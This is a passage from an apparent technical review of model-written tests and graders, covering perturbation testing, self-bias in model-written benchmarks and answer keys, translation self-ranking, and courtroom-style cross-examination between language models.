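This precaution makes it harder to compare the two models. Mistral lost 10 points on the easier questions and Qwen lost 6, but each model saw only the other's paraphrases. Mistral may be more sensitive to rewording, or Qwen may write harder or less faithful paraphrases. Navarro Carranza inspected the paraphrases, found that some had added or left out information, and notes that the measured drop partly reflects the paraphraser. Testing each model on its own paraphrases too would have helped to separate these possibilities.

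Averaging over tasks can also produce a low score by accident. Suppose that a writer's perturbations have a quality of 0.8 for short reviews and 0.2 for long articles. A target that fails half its tests on each task gets a score of (0.40 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.25. Another target fails 10% of its tests on reviews and 90% on articles. It also fails half its tests overall, but its score is (0.08 + 0.18) ÷ 2 = 0.13, because most of its failures are on articles, where the perturbations are poor.

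Something similar may have happened to Llama 2. It was fragile on most tasks, especially summaries, where it failed 99% of the tests. A small model may well be bad at perturbing long articles, and poor perturbations would score low even when they caused failures. We can't tell from the table whether this happened, because it combines all six tasks and gives only the product of failure rate and quality. Separate figures for each task would be much more informative.

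### Later experiments

No later study appears to have repeated METAL's comparison with newer models. Zheng and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2026, do not describe one. They warn that when a model tests another from the same family, shared training data and similar tendencies may distort the result. They recommend using models from different families to write, take and judge the tests, repeating each test, and checking violations for statistical significance.

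The LLMorph experiments from the previous section provide only an indirect hint. Hermes 2 failed more often than the other two targets, even though it had written many of its own tests. That would have been less likely if models had a large advantage on tests they wrote themselves. But Hermes 2 was also probably the weakest of the three models, and no second model wrote perturbations to compare with its own.

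The closest thing to a newer crossed design is Moore and Shah's *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025). They studied how GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet translate mathematical statements from ordinary language into the formal languages of proof checkers. Each model turned formal statements into ordinary language, and then each translated both sets of wordings back. The main oracle was a compiler, which accepts or rejects the formal code. The experiment used competition problems in Isabelle and university-level problems in Lean.

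| Target | Language | Original wording | GPT-4o-mini's wording | Claude's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Isabelle | 12.3% | **20.9%** | 13.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Isabelle | 10.7% | 12.7% | **8.2%** |
| GPT-4o-mini | Lean | 9.7% | **7.3%** | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lean | 37.5% | 45.3% | **47.2%** |

The figures show how often the first attempt compiled, with self-written wordings in bold. Self-written wordings average 20.9% and cross-written ones 19.7% (these averages aren't in the paper). A target that does better on its own wording exposes fewer failures, so the direction agrees with METAL, but the difference of about one point is tiny. The individual comparisons vary much more. In Isabelle, GPT-4o-mini did 7 points better on its own wording than on Claude's, while Claude did 4.5 points worse on its own.

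The pattern is more uneven when models get ten attempts at each problem. In Isabelle, the success rate is then almost 8 points higher on self-written wordings, chiefly because Claude succeeded on 70.9% of the problems in its own wording and 53.3% in GPT-4o-mini's. In Lean, there is no difference. It is hard to generalise from an effect that varies this much with the language and the number of attempts, particularly with only two models.

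The experiment also differs from METAL in important ways. The writer worked from the formal statement, which is essentially the correct answer, so its wording could contain hints that the original lacked. This may be why the new wordings often raised the success rate, even though perturbations aren't supposed to make a task easier. Also, code that compiles can still state the wrong theorem. Moore and Shah did score the code's word overlap with a reference version, but that is a crude guide to mathematical meaning.

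METAL's prompts asked for random changes, so its test writers were not trying to exploit weaknesses. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether a model would do better by aiming at its own weak points. The researchers asked seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, to make simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. Each model then had to change the description to flip its prediction. The inputs had only two to four features, so the researchers could collect predictions for every possible combination and find the smallest change that worked.

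When the instructions did not limit the size of the change, the models nearly always flipped their predictions, but often with huge edits. When asked to change a house so that it would be valued at over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases. When the instructions called for the smallest change, most edits were too small to flip the prediction. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only about 15% of the edits matched the smallest that would have worked.

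Unstable predictions don't explain the failures. For one model, 91% of the failed edits kept failing under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning and found none in which the model tried to predict its own answer. Explicitly telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

In a robustness test, edits that are too small would leave most labels unchanged and make the target look more reliable than it is. A self-written test could therefore find few faults because the writer cannot locate them, even if the target has many. However, the study includes no edits by a second model, which might be just as bad at finding the boundary where labels change.

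### Searching for effective combinations

A tester also has to decide which perturbations to run. Running METAL's 240 robustness relations on every text is already expensive, and combining them (for example, deleting some letters and replacing a word with a synonym in the same sentence) multiplies the possibilities. A 2025 paper by Hyun and colleagues treats the choice as a search problem with two goals, high effectiveness and low cost. It measures cost in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which providers usually charge for.

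The effectiveness score is again failure rate times quality. The paper illustrates it with "Nohin! All od fr purpe", the damaged review that METAL had presented as a failed test. This kind of perturbation scores 0.07, given an illustrative failure rate of 0.68 and quality of 0.11. A lighter one with a failure rate of 0.33 and a quality of 0.87 scores 0.29. The authors now call cases like the damaged review false errors.

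Their search uses genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection. It starts with 100 random groups of 3 to 30 relations. A relation can combine up to four perturbations. The program scores every group on 50 texts, favours the better ones, swaps parts between them and makes random changes, such as adding a relation or splitting a combination. It repeats this for more than a thousand rounds. One of the four algorithms merges effectiveness and cost into a single score with equal weights. The other three treat them as separate goals and look for good compromises.

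Hyun and colleagues tested the algorithms on sentiment analysis and summarising, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B as targets, and repeated each run 30 times. All four algorithms beat random search on every combination of task and target. MOEA/D found the best groups, but each sentiment run took roughly 12 to 18 hours, about three times as long as with the others, and summarising runs took nearly ten times as long as with the others. The version with a single merged score did nearly as well and would be more sensible for most testers.

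Combinations of perturbations made up only about a third of the relations that the four algorithms selected, although they vastly outnumber single perturbations. Leet spelling, added random words and synonyms were the most effective perturbations across both tasks and both targets, and the paper calls them "silver bullets". Cho and colleagues likewise found that effectiveness varied with the relation and the task but changed little from one model to another. For a tester with a limited budget, choosing the right perturbations may therefore matter more than choosing who writes them.

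A search that maximises failure rate times quality will favour perturbations whose quality the formula overrates, which could include added words. When a combination mixes perturbations that preserve meaning with ones that change it, it is no longer obvious whether the output should stay the same. Hyun and colleagues used similarity thresholds to settle such cases.

The 240 relations came from METAL, where models had produced three-quarters of the perturbations. Two of those models, PaLM and Llama 2, were predecessors of the new targets. The paper could have provided a second test of self-writing, at least within a model family, by reporting which writer's perturbations survived the search against each target, but it did not report this.

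## Questions and answer keys that models write for themselves

The tests in the last two sections start from an existing text and work without an answer key. A model can also write a complete exam, including the answer key. If it then takes that exam, the same gap in its knowledge can affect the questions, the key and its answers.

### From a task description to a finished test

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined two procedures for writing such exams, AttrPrompt and BenchMaker. In both, the model starts from a short description of the task and lists attributes that a question can have, such as its topic or the number of reasoning steps, with several possible values for each. A random draw then picks a combination, for example a probability question that takes three or four steps, and the model writes a matching question and the answer. Drawing a new combination each time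 varies the questions. BenchMaker also has the model correct its answers step by step and make the questions harder. Both procedures can run without anyone checking the answer key.

If a model scores 90% on an exam it wrote in this way, it may be good at the task. It may also have written questions that any model could answer, picked topics it knows well, or used phrasing that is easy for it to follow. Some of the answers marked correct may be wrong answers that match a wrong key. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the questions may be difficult or the key may be full of mistakes.

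A model's raw score can rise or fall on questions it wrote itself. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), a benchmark on public policy, GPT-4o gained about 7% on its own questions, while Claude lost about 15%. The paper describes Claude's loss as strictness towards its own reasoning, but Claude may simply write harder questions. Llama 4, which wrote none of the questions, scored from 82% to 89% depending on which model had written the test.

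### Measuring self-bias

To allow for differences in difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compare a model with a group of reference models that take the same test:

relative performance = model's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-made benchmark

Suppose a model scores 84% on its own test and the reference models average 70%, so its relative performance is 1.20. On a human-made benchmark, it scores 66% and the reference models average 60%, which gives 1.10. The self-bias is the difference, 0.10, or about seven points on the model's own test. If the model had just written an easy test, the reference models would have scored higher too, and the self-bias would have stayed near zero.

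Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote tests with BenchMaker and took the tests written by all seven. The human-made benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects that was used to test language understanding. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Later runs, which drew reference models from a pool of 16, gave 0.121 for mathematics, 0.080 for language understanding and 0.110 for a third task, commonsense reasoning. With the simpler AttrPrompt procedure, the figures for the three tasks were 0.143, 0.115 and 0.109, in the same order.

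Human-made benchmarks are an imperfect basis for comparison because their questions may have leaked into training data. A statistical test for leakage flagged two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. A model that has seen the human-made questions scores too high on them, which makes its measured self-bias too low and that of models that haven't seen them too high.

Leakage can't explain the average self-bias of 0.103, however. The seven models in the first experiment were also the reference models, so their relative scores on any test must average exactly 1. Leakage on the human-made benchmark can therefore only raise one model's self-bias by lowering another's. The average of 0.103 means that, on average, a model scored about 10% above the group's average on its own mathematics test.

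### Why a shared mistake counts as correct

Yuan and colleagues then looked for the source of this advantage by letting the model supply one part of the test at a time. The table shows each cause's effect as a percentage of the sum of the three effects.

| Possible cause | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | The key to human-written questions | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
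| Question domain | The questions, which another model reworded and answered | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | The wording of human-written questions | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

Wrong answer keys are the main problem because a model tends to make the same mistake when it writes the key and when it takes the test. Suppose it writes the question "A shirt costs £80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" The correct answer is £100, but the model adds 20% to £80 and writes £96 in the key. It then makes the same mistake on the test and gets the point, while a model that correctly answers £100 gets none.

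Each such error helps the test writer and hurts its competitors. Suppose a test has 100 questions and its key has 12 wrong answers. The test writer and another model each get 80 of the other 88 questions right. On the 12 questions with wrong keys, the writer repeats its mistake nine times and gives the right answer three times, while the other model is right every time. Graded against this key, the writer scores 89 and the other model 80, but the writer actually answered 83 questions correctly and the other model 92.

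An error rate of 12% is realistic for answer keys that models write. When Yuan and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini check such keys, it marked 87.7% of the answers correct on average, from 82% for keys written by Qwen-Plus to 93% for those by QwQ-32B.

The effect doesn't require a model to be consistent. Suppose that a model gives answer y with probability p(y), and another model gives it with probability q(y). If the first model writes the key and later answers the question afresh, the two answers match with probability Σp(y)². Its answer matches the other model's key with probability Σp(y)q(y). Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over a group of models, agreement with one's own key is at least as high as agreement with a key from the group. For two models the difference is

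½[Σp(y)² + Σq(y)²] − Σp(y)q(y) = ½Σ[p(y) − q(y)]² ≥ 0

Suppose one model answers £96 with probability 0.7 and £100 with probability 0.3, and the other with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. They match their own keys 58% and 68% of the time, but each other's only 38% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The result holds only for averages, though. A model whose answers vary can agree more often with another model's key than with its own. If a third model always answered £96, the first model would match its key 70% of the time.

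The percentages in the table are uncertain. In mathematics the three effects add up to 0.137, a third more than the self-bias of 0.103 they are meant to explain, so they must overlap or depend on how each one was measured. The effect of wrong keys, for instance, was measured on human-written questions, and a model may make more mistakes on those than on questions it chose itself. Hiring people to reword and answer every question was impractical, so o3-mini did this to measure the effect of the question domain, and its errors affect that figure. But the effect of wrong keys is several times larger than the others in both subjects, so only a large error would change the order.

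One explanation for METAL's results on the perturbation tests in the previous section was that models find their own wording easier. The small effect of style suggests that any such advantage is slight for exam questions.

### Translation, where there is no fixed key

On open-ended tasks, a model can favour itself even when its answer keys contain no errors. A text has many acceptable translations, for example, so someone has to grade them. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied the case where the same model writes the texts and grades the translations.

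Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. The prompts asked for a variety of topics, lengths and styles. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded its translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues converted the grades for each text into ranks, where 1 is best, and defined self-bias as

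self-bias = rank the model gives itself − average rank the other models give it

Here a negative number means that a model favours itself, which is the reverse of the sign convention in Yuan and colleagues' formula. Each column in the table of average ranks shows the ranks that one model gave to all three translators.

| Translator | Gemini writes and grades | GPT-4.1 writes and grades | Claude writes and grades |
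|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | **1.222** | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | **1.222** | 1.506 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | **1.123** |

Gemini gave itself an average rank of 1.222, and the other two models gave it 1.509 and 1.457, which average 1.483. Its self-bias is therefore 1.222 − 1.483 = −0.261. Each model came first on its own test, and Claude came last on both of the other models' tests. At most one of the three can be the best translator, so at least two of the tests would mislead someone choosing a model.

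The sizes of the three biases are less certain than their direction. Without ties, the ranks in each column would average 2, but they average 1.36 to 1.50, presumably because tied translations share the better rank. The average is lowest for Claude, which would mean that it gave the most ties. A grader that gives many ties improves everyone's rank, including its own. If each rank is measured against the average of its column, the biases become −0.26 for Gemini, −0.40 for GPT-4.1 and −0.44 for Claude. GPT-4.1 and Claude are then about equally biased, although their published biases are far apart.

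To find out how much of the bias comes from writing the texts, Xu and colleagues replaced the grader with MetricX-QE, a program that scores translations and is unrelated to the three models.

| Self-bias | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writing and grading | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the texts alone gave each model some advantage, though Claude's was small and, in a separate analysis of Aymara and Bemba, not statistically significant. The bias increased for all three when they also did the grading, which accounted for most of Claude's total bias. A later section covers how models grade their own work.

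### Repetitive texts

A model that writes test texts can gain an advantage by avoiding sentences it can't translate. In one version of the experiment, when the models also wrote a reference translation for each text, the texts were easier to translate, especially Gemini's. The average MetricX score for its Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73 (lower is better). A model that has to supply the answers may therefore favour questions it can answer. This doesn't fully explain self-bias, which remained when the models wrote only the texts.

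Xu and colleagues also point to a lack of variety. In Aymara and Bemba, each model's texts were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's kept repeating the same phrases, while none of Claude's did. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word more than 50 times near the end. Gemini's translation leaves out the repetition and ends with a sensible phrase about carrying out various other activities.

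Gemini would have an advantage on its own test if it were better than its competitors at repairing its own broken texts, but the evidence that it is better is weak. In Bemba, 81% of Gemini's translations of these texts kept the repetition, compared with 87% of GPT-4.1's and 95% of Claude's. In Aymara, the figures were 90%, 94% and 94%. The percentages imply only 37 broken texts in Bemba and 52 in Aymara, so Gemini repaired between two and five more than each competitor in each language.

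The evidence for variety as a cause is stronger. With MetricX-QE as the scorer, all three models had a smaller advantage on their 50 most varied texts than on their 50 most repetitive ones. The bias also shrank to within 0.15 of zero when the models wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba. All three write English well, and their English texts were about equally varied.

Results for chat prompts were similar but less consistent. Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias on English prompts and clear self-bias on Bemba ones. GPT-4.1's bias was nearly the same in both languages (−0.205 and −0.218), but on the English prompts it also ranked both competitors better than their other graders did, so ties may account for most of its apparent bias in English.

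The method's main limitation is that it treats the other two models' rankings as the truth. Those models favour themselves too, which pushes the third model down. If Claude were the best translator and ranked itself fairly, Gemini and GPT-4.1 would still place themselves above it, and the formula would make Claude look biased. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula measures preference relative to other models and that human rankings would be a better reference.

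### Questions taken from documents

More recent experiments have found little or no advantage for the test writer. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe MathArena, a platform that tests models on research mathematics. For one of its benchmarks, a model scans the abstracts of new papers and discards about 95% of them. It then reads each remaining paper in full and extracts a question that the paper answers, along with the answer and the passages that support it. A further automatic check looks for hints, missing assumptions and questions with more than one answer.

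A person normally reviews the remaining questions. Dekoninck and colleagues skipped this review to test whether the choice of question writer matters, and had three models each write 65 questions from papers published in September. Four models attempted every question twice, without tools. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with each model's score on its own questions in bold.

| Target | GPT-6.1 Sol's questions | Opus 5.5's questions | Gemini 4 Argon's questions |
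|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | **93.08** | 90.00 | 89.23 |
| Opus 5.5 | 83.85 | **82.31** | 70.77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.15 | 72.31 | **51.54** |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.46 | 60.77 | 47.69 |

The four models finished in the same order on all three sets. Gemini's lowest score was on its own questions, more than 20 points below its score on either of the other sets. Those questions were harder for all four models, but Gemini's score fell the most. Yuan and colleagues' self-bias formula can be adapted to these figures by using the other two writers' tests in place of the human-made benchmark and all four models as the reference group. This gives a self-bias of −0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, −0.01 for Opus and −0.17 for Gemini, so none of the three gained from writing the test.

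Gemini's questions seem to have been hard for the weaker models but not for the strongest one, GPT-6.1 Sol. Errors in the answer key probably don't explain the low scores. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers matched the key 89% of the time, which would be unlikely if many of the key's answers were wrong.

The experiment is small. Each question is worth about 1.5 points, so GPT-6.1 Sol's lead of three or four points on its own set amounts to two or three questions. The model also scored around 90% on every set, which leaves little room for an advantage to show. The unchanged order of the models is weak evidence by itself, because most gaps between neighbouring models are at least eight points, too wide for a modest self-bias to close. Gemini ran with medium reasoning effort because it kept failing at the high setting. This lowers its scores in general but doesn't explain why it did worst on its own questions.

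In *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with questions about industrial engineering. Qwen-Plus had written their benchmark from passages in textbooks, standards and research papers, instructed to base every answer on the passage supplied. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 write three new multiple-choice questions on each of 100 of those passages, and twelve models answered both sets of questions.

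The rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.79 (where 1 means an identical order), although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.91. Qwen-Plus scored 78.7% on its own questions and 80.0% on Claude's. Qwen-Plus and a smaller model from the same family averaged 2.2 points lower on the Qwen-written questions than on Claude's, while the other ten models averaged 0.5 points higher. The difference between the two groups is −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.4 to 1.1.

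That interval includes zero, so Wang and colleagues report no sign of favouritism. It also excludes an advantage as large as the self-bias of 0.058 that the SILENCER experiments found for language understanding. A bias of that size would be worth about four points on this test, well above the interval's upper limit of 1.1. But the comparison covers only two Qwen models, and for Qwen-Plus alone the interval is too wide to exclude such an advantage. No Claude model took the test, so the comparison is also only half of a crossed design.

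### Where the answer comes from

These results conflict with the earlier ones, and the source of the answer key may explain why. In the SILENCER experiments, the test writer worked out the answers itself, so the key included its mistakes. In the two later experiments, the writer took the answers from documents it was given. It could still misread a document, but it didn't have to solve the problem, and it wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake when solving the problem without the document. This explanation is an inference, because no experiment described here has had the same models write one set of questions from documents and another from memory.

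*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) contains artificial patient records and questions about them. The developers fixed each patient's medical facts before Kimi 2.5 Thinking wrote the notes. When GPT 5.3 rewrote the notes for 100 patients, the answers stayed the same and the ranking of the models was essentially unchanged. GPT also did worse on the records it had written than on Kimi's. The model writing the notes controlled only their wording, so these results fit the SILENCER experiments, in which wording was the least important cause of self-bias.

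In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning from outlines of each field, and ten models answered them. Automatic checks removed questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong key, from 3.5% of GPT-5-mini's questions to 14.1% of a Qwen model's. On the remaining questions, models gained or lost on tests from their own developer, but the effects varied between tests and were usually modest. The paper calculates the effect by subtracting a model's average score on other developers' tests from its average on its own developer's. This doesn't adjust for difficulty, so a developer whose models write hard tests will seem to have a disadvantage.

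*DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, likewise found no significant advantage for models from the writer's family. Rankings based on each writer's tasks alone correlated at 0.91 or higher. The categories and difficulty levels came from records of how developers work, and people reviewed the tasks, so the writers had limited freedom.

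Test questions written by different models can produce similar rankings but different scores. *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark based on epidemiology articles, compared questions written by a Qwen model with new ones written by a DeepSeek model. The 13 models tested ranked in much the same order on both sets, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.81 for two types of question. But with the DeepSeek model's questions, the average score rose from 77% to 88% on one type and fell from 52% to 40% on the other. The comparison used only 50 articles for each type.

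There is also some evidence that document-based tests agree with human-made ones. Across 28 models, scores on MathArena's question-and-answer benchmark correlated at 0.95 with scores on FrontierMath, which human experts wrote. *SHELF* (2026) cites a study by Majurski and Matuszek in which tests based on real documents reproduced the rankings from human-made benchmarks. It also cites Gill and colleagues, who found that model-written versions of two reading tests were valid but easier for models than the originals. High correlations across models of very different ability can also hide a bias of a few points, enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

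A test can also be based on a document without taking its answers from the document. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests graders with pairs of conversations. A model writes two conversations about the same document and plants one flaw in one of them. The grader has to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw, and the type of flaw, from a list of seven that includes evasion and self-contradiction.

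The document determines whether the factual claims in those conversations are true, but the answer key records the flaw that the writing model was told to plant. The test therefore depends partly on that model's idea of what evasion looks like, which the same model might recognise more easily when grading, though a separate model checks that each flaw appears as intended. If the explanation above is right, a document protects against self-bias only when the answer comes from the document.

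Another possible explanation is the age of the models. The writers in the SILENCER experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, while those in the MathArena comparison are from 2026. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes in their answer keys, so their self-bias might have shrunk even without documents.

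## Follow-up questioning by a second model

The exams in the previous section were complete before the target answered anything. In *LM vs LM*, Roi Cohen and colleagues proposed a courtroom-style method in which a second model bases its follow-up questions on the target's answers.

### The three stages

In this method, a second model, the examiner, receives a claim that the target has made and writes questions to check it, which the target answers one at a time. The examiner reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds, then has to decide whether the claim is correct. If it reaches no clear verdict, which happened in 9% to 15% of examinations, the claim counts as rejected. The examiner both writes and grades the test without an answer key, judging the claim by whether the target's answers are consistent with one another.

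In one example, the target claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, who the wife of Zeus is, whether Hera has anything to do with marriage, and whether other gods do. This time the target named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and described Hera as the wife of Zeus and the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner then asked about the role of Hymenaeus, and the target confirmed that he is considered the god of marriage. The examiner concluded that the original claim was incorrect.

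The target contradicted itself as soon as it was given the original question again in plain form. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found rephrasings of the original question in about 60% of them. Other questions checked what the claim implied. For the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, one question was whether he is known for directing films.

### How many false claims it caught

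The claims came from the targets' answers to 1,000 questions from each of four collections: LAMA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. The collections cover trivia, questions from real users, and simple facts about people, places and works. ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examined their own claims, and ChatGPT also examined those of LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model.

The simplest alternative was to ask the target whether it was sure. The table gives precision, recall and F1 in per cent, averaged over the four collections. Precision is the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. Three of the published F1 scores don't match their precision and recall, so the F1 averages use recalculated values.

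| Target | Examiner | "Are you sure?" | One examination | Majority of three | No follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 81 / 27 / 40 | 82 / 74 / 77 | 85 / 79 / 82 | 81 / 71 / 75 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 76 / 20 / 32 | 77 / 68 / 72 | 81 / 75 / 78 | 73 / 68 / 70 |
| LLaMA-7B | ChatGPT | 67 / 26 / 35 | 81 / 69 / 75 | 84 / 76 / 79 | 81 / 68 / 74 |

Questioning by a second model mainly improves the recall of false claims. When asked whether they were sure, the target models reaffirmed about three-quarters of their false claims, while a single examination caught around 70% of them.

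The contribution of the follow-up questions is less clear. Cohen and colleagues describe a large loss without them. With GPT-3 in both roles, F1 fell from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions and from 77.2 to 71.1 on TriviaQA. But the higher figures come from a majority vote over three examinations. Compared with a single examination, the losses are only 0.2 and 1.0 points, and the average loss over all pairings and collections is about 1.4. The three examinations differ because the follow-up questions vary at random, so a version without follow-ups probably had no differing results to vote on. If so, most of the reported loss comes from the lack of a vote, and the first batch of questions accounts for most of the method's performance.

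### Why the pairings can't be compared

In two of the three pairings, the "second model" is the same model with a different prompt, so most of this evidence concerns self-examination. Cohen and colleagues consider this setup cleaner because both roles have the same knowledge. Only the third pairing, in which ChatGPT examines LLaMA, is cross-examination. The reverse pairing is missing because LLaMA did not work well as an examiner.

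The table is weak evidence that ChatGPT examines itself slightly better than it examines LLaMA, because the two models' claims were false at different rates. On PopQA, 54% of ChatGPT's claims were false, compared with 75% of LLaMA's. When most claims are false, even careless rejections are usually right. An examiner that rejected every one of LLaMA's PopQA claims would have a precision of 75%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 86, which is better than the 82.5 from taking the majority verdict of three examinations.

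Examinations with similar scores can also differ greatly in how often the examiner rejects correct claims. In single examinations on PopQA, precision was 84% for ChatGPT's claims and 85% for LLaMA's, and recall was 77% and 74%. Together with the shares of false claims, these figures imply that the examiner rejected about 18% of ChatGPT's correct claims and 39% of LLaMA's. A fair comparison would need a crossed design that uses the same claims throughout.

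Another difficulty is that ChatGPT has more factual knowledge than LLaMA. It may have rejected some of LLaMA's claims because of that knowledge, regardless of LLaMA's answers under questioning. The other methods in the comparison all rely on LLaMA's confidence or its reports of its own knowledge, and none has ChatGPT judge the claims without questioning LLaMA. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the examiner's verdict depends on the examination.

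### False beliefs that agree with each other

The method can fail when a target's wrong answers support one another. In one examination, ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners, when it has six. Under questioning, ChatGPT said that it has eight faces, 12 edges and eight vertices, with three edges meeting at each vertex. The examiner, also ChatGPT, found that these answers supported the claim and accepted it.

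Some of these answers are consistent with each other. If three edges meet at each of eight vertices and every edge has two ends, there must be 12 edges. But that describes a cube, which has six faces, not eight. For any solid of this kind, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces must equal 2, and here it is 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. Finding this contradiction required geometry that the examiner did not apply.

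In the sample of 96 examinations, the target gave at least one wrong answer during questioning in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, and in about half of the cases where the examiner caught one. The 80% is a rough figure because the sample contained only 48 mistaken verdicts, including rejections of correct claims. Cohen and colleagues suggest that when the examiner accepts a false claim, the target may hold a large set of false beliefs consistent with each other.

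A further experiment by Cohen and colleagues fits this explanation. They had the models give wrong answers on purpose, such as placing Fontenay in Antarctica. In single examinations, ChatGPT rejected 84% to 98% of its deliberate falsehoods, depending on the collection, compared with 71% to 77% of its genuine mistakes. The model's other answers will conflict with a deliberate falsehood but may not conflict with a genuine mistake. However, deliberate falsehoods can also be more absurd, which would in itself make them easier to reject.

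Giving the target outside information reduces errors but doesn't remove the need for an examination. When GPT-3 read three Wikipedia passages before answering, its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 50% to 66%. The examination still caught 76% of the remaining false claims, with 87.5% precision.

### Follow-ups that test depth

Later work used follow-up questions to find out how much a target knows about a subject. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 questions on 1,000 topics and graded the answers of eight models. It asked a follow-up only if it had judged the first answer correct. For example, Flan-T5, a model from Google, correctly named silicon as the main material in semiconductor devices. When GPT-4 then asked about the advantages of silicon, Flan-T5 replied that silicon is a nonrenewable resource and the most abundant element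 on Earth, which doesn't answer the question.

Six of the eight models scored clearly lower on the follow-ups than on the first round. Flan-T5 fell from 26% to 15%, and LLaMA-65B from 63% to 53%. ChatGPT stayed near 100%. The paper attributes the drops to more complicated questions, but the type of question may explain them. Some first-round questions required only recalling a fact, while others required explanation or analysis. The weaker models did best on recall, but a follow-up like the one about silicon requires an explanation. For five of the six models, the follow-up score lies between the first-round scores for explanation and analysis, and for the sixth it is 0.1 points below that range. The follow-ups therefore seem to have been about as hard as first-round questions of the same type.

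When GPT-4 compared two answers, it agreed with human annotators 85% of the time. In a pilot study with questions from Natural Questions, 18 of its 100 judgements were wrong, which the researchers attributed to gaps in its knowledge. They therefore had GPT-4 write the questions as well. Experts checked 100 of its answers to its own questions and found them all correct. Asking only questions it can answer should make GPT-4 a more dependable grader, but the test then leaves out whatever GPT-4 does not know.

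In *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o question the target model much as an interviewer questions a job candidate. GPT-4o altered a question from an existing benchmark and put it to the target. If the target got it wrong, GPT-4o pointed out the error without giving away the answer and let the target try again. GPT-4o then asked follow-up questions. Unlike the examiner in the courtroom method, it had a reference solution, taken from the benchmark.

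When tested on altered competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o solved 44% on the first attempt and 64% by the third, after two rounds of feedback. GPT-3.5 rose from 8% to 35%. A single score would not show this ability to use corrections, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depends on helpful hints.

GPT-4o answered 99% of the follow-ups correctly after solving a problem and only 17% after failing one. The interview reports show that the target had to explain its reasoning after a success and answer a request for clarification after a failure, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o also had the highest overall follow-up score on all three tasks in the comparison, between 92% and 94%. But it conducted all the interviews, including its own, so its high scores could reflect ability, bias toward itself, or both.

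Altering the questions had a clearer benefit. Kim and colleagues trained copies of an open model, OLMoE, on the test questions to imitate leakage. These copies averaged 69% on the original mathematics problems but 12% after the interviewer altered them, for instance by replacing a number with an unknown. Copies that had not seen the test questions fell from 8% to 5%. The alterations removed most of the advantage from leakage, though the copies trained on the questions still scored more than twice as high as the others.

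Four of the researchers checked samples of the interviewer's work and found about 90% of it acceptable. The mistakes included criticising something the target had got right, repeating the same feedback, and treating the reference solution as the only correct one. Any of these mistakes could lose points for a target that was right to begin with.

### Checking altered versions of an answer

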